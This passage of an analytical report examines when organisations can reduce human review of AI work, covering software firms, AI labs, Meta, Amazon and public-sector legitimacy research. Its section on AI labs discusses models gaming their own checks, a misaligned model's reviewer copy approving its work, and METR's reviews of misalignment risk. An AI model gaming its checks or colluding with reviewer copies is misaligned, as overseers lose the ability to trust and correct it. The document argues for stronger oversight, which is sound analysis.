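Outsiders may also struggle to reverse a decision once a programme is running. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter on their concerns, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, but the pilot continued. The case for suspension was weaker then than it would have been later, because physicians were still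 approving every renewal and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

Utah addresses the worry about reversal by making its exemptions expire. Each exemption lasts at most 12 months, though the state can extend it twice or end the agreement at any time. If the exemption isn't renewed, the ordinary rules apply again. A company can likewise set an end date for every decision to drop prior review, so that the manager who wants less review has to justify it again with new evidence.

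An expiry date is useful only if somebody can take over the work. Utah's patients could go back to ordinary doctors, but a company that has replaced its only experts has nobody to take over. A company can avoid this by keeping trained people in other jobs, having them review on some days, and occasionally restoring full review for a day to test whether they can cope. If sampling instead of full review saves $180,000 a month and this reserve costs $40,000 a month, the net saving is $140,000.

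## What happened when software companies and AI labs stopped requiring human review?

Companies that loosened human review shipped far more code. At the best-documented company, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, but that measure misses many kinds of error. Most companies still have people review much of what AI writes. AI labs run an additional risk because their models increasingly write and check the code used to build the next model.

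A developer who wants to change a program usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and discuss. Once someone approves it, the developer merges it into the main code. AI has strained this form of prior review by making pull requests much easier to write.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers could use AI coding tools without spending limits.

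The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI caused between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. They give a range because part of the rise occurred among all developers at once and could have had other causes.

The company's total pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the company shifted much of the reviewing to AI.

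| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests more than tripled. Of every 100 pull requests before the mandate, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

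Human review also appears to have become less thorough. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A careful reviewer may have nothing to add, but if reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on.

The company did not get faster at careful review either. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment from a person took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. In 2026, they took more than about 73 hours. Waiting times across all changes fell after peaking in 2025, but only because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began letting AI review and approve some pull requests automatically.

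### What reverts cannot show

A wave of bad code should produce more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower or less visible damage.

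Developers revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and even then they may prefer to repair it, especially if AI can write the repair in minutes or if later changes depend on the faulty one. A revert count also includes spelling mistakes and outages equally, and it does not show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer increased 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. More failures hurt the company's customers, even if those failures make up a smaller share of changes.

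Bug fixes per developer rose even more, by 2.6 times. The researchers had no records linking each fix to the bug it repaired, so they couldn't tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The company could find out by tracing each bug to the change that caused it. To learn what human review contributes, it could also have people review a random sample of low-risk changes and compare how many bugs the reviewed and unreviewed ones later cause. Without random selection, the comparison would mislead, because people tend to review the riskier changes.

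### Open-source projects and the wider industry

Review has also shifted towards AI on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code after AI agents began reviewing. In projects that waited for agents and then adopted them rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. Projects that had rushed to adopt earlier, simpler AI reviewers saw no significant gain.

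Zhong and colleagues measured quality by "review smells", which are warning signs in the process, such as a very large change or a missing description. They found at least one in 69–76% of reviews by people alone and in 78–94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one smell, where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI tool that reads everything meets that definition automatically, so the result does not show that AI review let more bugs through. Relying on one reviewer is still risky, because any type of fault it tends to miss can get through in every change it reviews.

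When an agent started the review, it typically posted a summary of the change, and a person replied with one short comment. One person approved a bug fix, writing, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects. Of those with any recorded review, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. People sometimes read a change without leaving a comment, so they probably reviewed a larger share than these figures show.

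Companies say they rely more on people than on AI agents to review AI-generated code. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of those surveyed, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, so many organisations evidently do both.

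But the manual review may be shallow. 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the finding that 45% consider review capacity their biggest bottleneck, but less to gain from the finding that most companies still review by hand.

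Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users, while 30% said theirs track how much AI they use. Most of these organisations could therefore reduce human review without being able to tell whether more defects reached users.

CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review, according to its chief executive, Harjot Gill. It records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for review, a person reviews that engineer's changes until the record improves, but this system depends on engineers to recognise which changes are risky.

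### Did Amazon bring people back?

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that the company would start requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's report, which described an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology.

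Amazon publicly denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. The reported sign-off rule is therefore disputed and isn't an established case of a company restoring human review.

There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily made it harder to change its most important systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for such changes and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the policy covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives its duration as 90 days. Amazon's denial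 is compatible with these reports if the extra checks applied to every change in those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring review of AI-written code would not have caught this, because there was no AI-written code to review. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Both points are reasons to choose which changes to review by how much they could break. Gill similarly recommends that changes to payments, access rights or database structure be reviewed by an engineer responsible for that area, regardless of who or what wrote them.

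### Meta's product-risk reviews

Meta planned to automate a different kind of review, in which staff assess whether a new feature could harm users. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of the American broadcaster NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, AI would soon handle up to 90% of these assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it was released to users. Under the new process, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

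Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still assess novel and complex issues. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

NPR reported a plan, so we can't tell from its account whether more harmful features got through. But the case shows why results from software may not carry over to other work. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and developers can often restore the old version within minutes. But if a feature exposes teenagers to strangers, the harm may take months to come to light, and removing the feature does not undo it. The AI would also depend on questionnaire answers from a team that wants to launch, whereas an experienced assessor can ask about something the questionnaire leaves out.

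### The OpenAI team that made human review optional

In August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started building an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that after five months the team had grown to seven and merged about 1,500 pull requests. The product contained roughly a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Hundreds of people inside the company had used the product, and some outsiders were testing it. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

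The engineers may review pull requests but do not have to. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents to review it too. Codex then revises the change until all the reviewing agents approve it, and often merges it itself. It is supposed to consult a person only when a decision needs human judgement.

The team spent much of its time building other checks to replace human review. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it as a user would, and record videos of a bug before and after the repair. It can also read the product's logs, so an engineer can ask it to make sure the program starts in under 800 milliseconds. Automated rules control which parts of the code may depend on which others. When an engineer notices a recurring problem, the team adds the lesson to the documentation or turns it into a rule that applies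 to every later change.

People still choose the work, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. Codex can merge a change without them, so for most individual changes they are "on the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms.

Lopopolo defends the loose rules on merging by arguing that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Under the cost rule, this holds for some products. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, a reviewer would catch 60% of the faults, and each review costs $50, including the delay. Review is then worth its cost only if an escaped fault costs more than about $1,670, even if the reviewer never spoils a good change. If a button stops working in an internal tool, an agent may be able to fix it for a few dollars. A large retailer loses far more if its checkout is down for six hours, as Amazon's was in its worst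 outage that week.

Lopopolo adds that the same approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced little. When output is high, waiting delays more work, but faults are no less serious, and they can become more serious if they go unnoticed. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, seven engineers merge about 120 in a working week, and some of those may build on a fault from Monday.

Codex copied patterns that already existed in the team's code, including poor ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. This took a fifth of their week and could not keep pace, so they wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. The lost Fridays were a consequence of reviewing less that a count of reverts would not have included.

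Lopopolo does not report how many faults reached users, and says the team does not know whether the design of such a product will stay coherent over several years. The team also built its product from scratch around the agent's needs. A bank that let agents merge changes into a 30-year-old payment system would not have the purpose-built checks, and its mistakes would be harder to correct.

### How much of AI labs' work does AI do?

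As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The daily amount of code per engineer was 8 times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and over 45 times in the third.

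Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Lines of code overstate real output, but they are a reasonable guide to how much reviewers have to read. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up.

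In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models overrate Claude's work, managers may think it needs less supervision than it does.

### What automated reviewers catch

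At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

All of these bugs had escaped whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them is a considerable improvement. But the result does not show that the automated reviewer can replace people. The test excluded bugs that human reviewers caught, because those never caused an incident, and the automated reviewer might have missed many of them.

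In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged, and 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught before merging. If these projects had replaced their human reviewers with this AI, it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs those reviewers caught.

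AI reviewers are improving fast. The best overall score on the test rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, and newer models may do better. But scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where a reviewer more often needs to know how the rest of the system works. AI reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes, which are hard for people too. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it cannot measure how well AI detects the kinds that everyone misses.

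OpenAI also has AI review every pull request. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose to let their AI reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to raise a problem only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of a person checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

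That is sensible for a tool that assists people, but a company that drops human review should set its automated reviewer to report more possible problems. An agent can check a doubtful comment far more cheaply than an engineer can, and no one is left to catch problems the reviewer does not report. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety.

### When the same model writes and checks

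A second reviewer is most useful if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 70% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 9% of faults escape both. But suppose they are copies of one model that always misses the same fifth of the faults, and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each copy still catches 70% overall, but about 21% of faults escape both, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 20%.

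A person with a lower catch rate than the model could still add much more than another copy of the model. If she catches 40% of every kind of fault, including those the model cannot detect, adding her to the two copies cuts the share of faults that escape from 21% to about 13%. A third copy would cut it only to just over 20%. A company that compared reviewers by their average catch rates would wrongly choose the third copy. The right choice depends on how often people catch faults that the model misses, so a company should measure this before it drops human review.

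OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known issues, it consistently detected a larger share of them in human-written code than in code written by Codex. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of bugs when reviewing as when writing, or because Codex avoids the obvious bugs and leaves only those that are hard for any reviewer to find.

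The gap was smaller in everyday use. Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on Codex-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But this measure covers only the problems the reviewer noticed. The test on known issues has a similar limitation, because an earlier AI reviewer had raised those issues before people confirmed them. If successive models share a blind spot, neither measure will detect it.

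Yang and colleagues found that using several agents to review a change improved performance by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Instructing one agent to explore the code more thoroughly improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. These results are consistent with agents built on the same model tending to miss the same bugs, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

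Companies can make their checks more independent by using models from different developers, although models trained on similar data may still share faults. Running the program is often a better check than asking another model to review it, because a crash does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. But if the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, both can contain the same mistake.

### Why shared faults matter more at AI labs

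At most companies, a fault that every automated reviewer misses will eventually lead a customer to complain. AI labs also use their models to work on the code that trains and tests the next model, and a fault there may change that model slightly without prompting any complaint.

Suppose a lab asks its model to write a filter that removes evasive answers from the training data. The model misinterprets the request, and its filter also removes honest admissions of uncertainty. A copy of the model reviews the filter, interprets the request the same way, and approves it. A new model trained on the filtered data learns to sound more confident than it should. If the old model also wrote the test for honesty, that test may count admissions of uncertainty as evasions, so the new model passes. The new model then helps write and check the filter for the next model.

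No model in this example intends harm. A model with goals its developers did not want would be more dangerous, because a reviewer with the same goals might have a reason to approve its work. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that a model has learned to game its own checks, but have no clean way to measure this directly.

A person could notice the mistake by reading a sample of the filtered answers, without understanding the code. So labs that cannot have people read every change can still have them examine the training data, the tests and the finished model's behaviour. These checks take far fewer hours than line-by-line review, and the people doing them are less likely to make the same mistake as the model.

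### Outside assessments of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and outside reviewers have examined parts of them. In a May 2026 review, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate.

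Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

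METR reached a similar conclusion in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

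In both reviews, METR's agreement depended largely on what the models could not yet do, so it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. If human review shrinks at the same time, the lab loses a safeguard as its need for safeguards grows. METR's reviews show that outside experts can find weaknesses in a safety argument that Anthropic had considered good enough to publish. They do not show that Anthropic's models are dangerous.

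### Can AI judge safety research?

AI can already do some safety research very well when success is easy to measure. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

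Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to score. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the chance is higher for the best of several models, so this is only weak evidence that the best model could judge proposals at all.

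Three newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored close to chance and one scored below it, although all three are much stronger than their predecessors at many other tasks. Perhaps judging research proposals requires a skill that their training does not reward. Some of the experts' labels may also be wrong, since people are estimated to match them only about three-quarters of the time.

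A lab that let its models choose which safety research to pursue would therefore be relying on an ability they have not shown. It would also learn of its mistakes slowly, because a poor choice of project can waste months without any visible failure. A lab with limited expert time has good reason to spend more of it on choosing projects and scoring rules, and less on reading code that automated tests can check.

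## What does human review add to legitimacy, beyond catching errors?

Human review can make a decision more legitimate if the reviewer hears the person affected, gives reasons and can change the outcome. A reviewer who only approves the AI's draft adds little, although experiments suggest that the public still gives organisations credit for having one.

A decision can have a good result without being legitimate. If an insurer refused claims by drawing lots and happened to refuse only fraudulent ones, it still could not give those claimants a reason for refusing them. A fair process can also produce a wrong result, as when a court hears both sides and believes the wrong witness. And people may accept a decision only because the organisation misled them about how it was made.

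Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, distinguish three kinds of perceived legitimacy: input (whether citizens have a say), throughput (whether the process is fair and open) and output (whether decisions achieve their goals and suit people). Catching errors improves the output. The other benefits of review mostly concern the process rather than input, since a claims handler who reviews a decision does not give customers a say in what their policy covers.

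### Someone to answer for the decision

People harmed by a decision often want someone to answer for it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect outputs and takes responsibility for the corrections. Someone in her position needs power over the model, but could supervise it by checking samples and complaints, without approving every loan. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to make someone responsible for each AI system, but a weaker reason to review every output before it is used.

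A person's approval of an AI output does not show that the organisation can justify it. Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, gives the example of an AI summary of a regulation that someone reads, finds plausible and approves. Weeks later, the organisation has to defend a decision based on the summary. It knows who approved the summary, but nobody can reconstruct the reasons for its interpretation of the regulation. Rochia wants organisations to verify the inputs, assumptions and alternative readings behind an output. This takes much longer than reading the output, so most organisations could do it only for decisions they may have to defend.

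The difference between accuracy and legitimacy matters most when a client is paying for judgement. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI, and the government department said that the recommendations had not changed. Even if the recommendations were sound, the department had paid Deloitte to check its evidence before putting its name to the report. Readers who find an invented quotation also have less reason to trust the parts they cannot check.

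### Being heard and given reasons

Someone who has lost a benefit may want to tell her side and learn why she lost it. A handler who reads the AI's draft and clicks "approve" has not heard from her. An organisation can also offer hearings and reasons without having someone review the decision beforehand, so her wish for them supports review only if the reviewer provides them.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) compared human and AI judges. Innovation Origins reports that participants gave human judges an average of 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly less than 4. But when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret, participants thought the process was as fair as one in which a human judge did neither.

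Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how giving reasons affected the perceived fairness of decisions among 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official letters, such as one refusing a child a daycare place. Some carried an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters did not explain the individual case, participants rated the human decisions about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When the letters did explain it, for example by saying that the chosen daycare centres were full, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. The study's estimates imply that an automated decision with such an explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reasons at all.

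An organisation with limited staff time might therefore make its decisions seem fairer by explaining them properly than by having an official sign them. But empty reasons helped too. Telling applicants only that the decision followed the applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Reasons make a decision more legitimate only if they are the actual grounds for it, because otherwise the applicant cannot challenge the real ones.

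In interviews, Yurrita and her colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes how a public authority should use AI in decisions that affect them. The interviewees wanted help understanding and contesting decisions, and they wanted to know who was responsible. A reviewer they never see can at most give them clarity about who was responsible.

### Decisions a machine should not make alone

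Some people object to automated decisions even when they are accurate and well explained. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites legal scholars who argue that human intervention protects dignity, because data can never fully determine who a person is. On this view, a parole board owes a prisoner a review by someone who can recognise that he has changed, even if a risk score better predicts who will reoffend. Some laws give people a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

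An official who simply reads off the score also treats the prisoner as data, so nominal review does not satisfy the dignity argument. The reviewer has to consider the prisoner as an individual and be willing to disagree with the machine, which is more than accountability requires.

The argument also needs limits, since few people would feel degraded by an automatic parking barrier. It is strongest when a decision condemns someone or takes away their liberty, family or livelihood.

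### Room for the unusual case

Suppose a customer files a claim two days late because she was in hospital. The insurer's AI applies the deadline correctly and refuses the claim, but a handler with discretion could waive the deadline. The refusal would not count as an error in a catch rate. Yurrita and colleagues explain that officials who deal with the public adapt a policy to individual circumstances as they decide. An AI system instead places each person on one side of a boundary, and any correction comes later.

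Discretion can make decisions fairer. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. The researchers calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced larger disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the staff's decisions did. The staff also appeared to reduce disparities in health more than the algorithm would have, but that difference was not statistically significant.

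Discretion can also let officials favour people they like. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing permits. For visas, and for parking permits that officials issued under fairly fixed rules, participants preferred 75% human involvement, the highest option. But when officials had wide discretion over parking permits, participants preferred 25%. Perhaps they feared favouritism. An organisation can guard against it by making reviewers record why they departed from a rule and checking whether they treat similar people alike.

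### Do people accept AI decisions more when a person reviews them?

In most experiments, human review makes decisions seem more legitimate to people, though the effect is often small. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans recruited online to judge procedures for deploying police, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and rated it from 1 to 7.

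| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A person without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's assessment and always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |

Participants rated the procedure 0.56 points fairer with thorough review than with full automation, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Light review added only 0.20 points, but this was enough to make the ratings statistically indistinguishable from those for a procedure with no algorithm. Participants preferred thorough review partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But expected accuracy explained almost none of their dislike of full automation, which suggests that they valued human involvement for its own sake. Even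 so, they rated full automation above the midpoint of the scale.

The amount of scrutiny mattered even less in two later experiments, in which a total of 7,651 people rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*). Participants thought an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a judge consulted the algorithm and kept the final say, even if she scrutinised its recommendation only minimally. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

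The benefit of human review therefore remains even when people know in advance that the review is cursory. These experiments did not test what happens when an organisation promises proper review and people later learn that the reviewer barely looked. Someone who learns this after losing her benefits may feel deceived, and she has much more at stake than a survey participant. Information about AI does affect trust: in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), learning about AI's practical benefits in routine tasks raised participants' trust in government, while learning about the tensions in delegating to AI reduced it below the level for human officials.

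Human review also reassures some groups less than others. In the experiments on judges, it closed the gap between human and AI judges completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to an earlier summary of the research by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE (2025), Black participants also saw a smaller gap to begin with. People who distrust officials may be less reassured by having one involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that few of the local police were Black.

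Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that participants in Starke and Lünich's German experiment consistently saw fully automated decisions as illegitimate, but were more favourable when AI supported human decision-makers.
- Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. They rated a person working with AI as more able and benevolent than AI alone, but two earlier studies had found no significant difference in perceived fairness.
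- Horvath and colleagues found that human involvement affected people's choices much less than cost and accuracy did. It also did little to make people accept an inaccurate system.
- *Algorithmic governance* (2025) surveyed 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior administrators about child protection. Human discretion and transparency increased perceived legitimacy in both groups, but more among the administrators, so officials may overestimate how much these features reassure the public.

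An organisation should therefore not use public acceptance to judge whether its review is good enough. If the public gives almost as much credit for a glance as for a proper check, a manager who cares only about acceptance will choose the glance. Acceptance can also change, as *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found in a two-wave survey.

### Designing oversight around distrust

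Laux proposes six principles for public bodies, meant to give people better reason to trust human oversight of AI. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust officials more readily when elections limit their time in office and courts can overrule them, and Laux applies the same idea to the people who oversee AI.

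The first is justification, meaning that a public body should show that its reviewers are competent, preferably by testing them. The second is periodical mandates, under which it would rotate outside auditors so that they do not go easy on a client to keep its business. The third is to have groups make important decisions, because one person may be biased or corrupt. The fourth limits each overseer's powers, and the fifth lets people challenge poor oversight through complaints, appeals or courts. The last is transparency, which includes disclosing whether human involvement is real and how well reviewers performed when tested.

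These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on regularly has less time to learn how a system works. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, and Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgements. Two reviewers can still catch more errors than one if either can block a decision, but they may also block more correct decisions.

Publishing test results would make human-washing harder. If an agency has to disclose that its reviewers catch 15% of errors, it cannot easily present them as a strong safeguard. But Laux derives his six principles from democratic theory and does not test whether agencies that adopt them oversee AI better. The case for the principles is also weaker for private firms, because their customers can usually go elsewhere, though switching helps little if every insurer uses similar software.

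### What Robodebt removed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm that can follow when a government removes human checks from decisions about people's income. The scheme used simple automation, not AI. From 2015, software spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, and the welfare agency compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

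Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt's software would spread her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have failed to report earnings while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated many such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

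In 2023, the Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

A reviewer who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved these debts, because the averages were correct. The scheme needed people with the authority to drop a claim, who would ask whether each person owed the money. It also needed someone to ask whether averaging was lawful, because that one question could have protected everyone.

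Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal overturned some debts, but the government kept using the same method on other people. An appeal system protects the public only if successful appeals lead the organisation to correct the rule and look for other people harmed by it.

### Could appeals replace prior review?

The strongest objection to routine review is that a better AI system with a working appeals process might be fairer. Human officials get tired and treat similar people differently. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* notes that judges' cognitive and social biases can make their judgments less accurate, which some people cite as a reason to automate judicial work. Green argued that nominal review also gives false reassurance and leaves the official with the blame.

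Consistency is valuable, but a biased AI system can affect every case in the country, not only the cases one judge hears. However, it is easier to test a system on thousands of invented cases than to test a judge. Winter compares human and AI judges on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence, which is better than holding AI to a standard that people do not meet. An accuracy test would miss the threat to independence, because whoever controls the software could influence every court that uses it. Researchers in several disciplines have studied how reliable and fair AI-assisted judging is, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes their work as fragmented, with differing assumptions and concepts.

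How well appeals work depends on how many of the people wrongly refused use them. Suppose an insurer's AI refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. If staff check every refusal and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 300. If the insurer relies on appeals instead, and 90% of justified appeals succeed, it corrects 300 errors only if two-thirds of the wrongly refused customers appeal. If a tenth of them appeal, it corrects 45.

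But reviewing only appeals can give each customer who appeals much more attention. If checking each of 10,000 refusals takes ten minutes and 1,000 customers appeal, the insurer could spend 100 minutes on each appeal in the same total time. That is long enough to speak to the customer, examine new evidence and explain the result. Horvath and colleagues found that an appeals system increased acceptance and perceived fairness.

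Appeals favour people with the time, confidence and documents to pursue them. An organisation can make them fairer by keeping the process short, suspending the decision while it considers the appeal, and checking a sample of cases that nobody appealed. For small, reversible decisions, an accurate automated system that gives people the real reasons for its decisions and offers this kind of appeal is probably fairer than a rushed official who approves every AI output.

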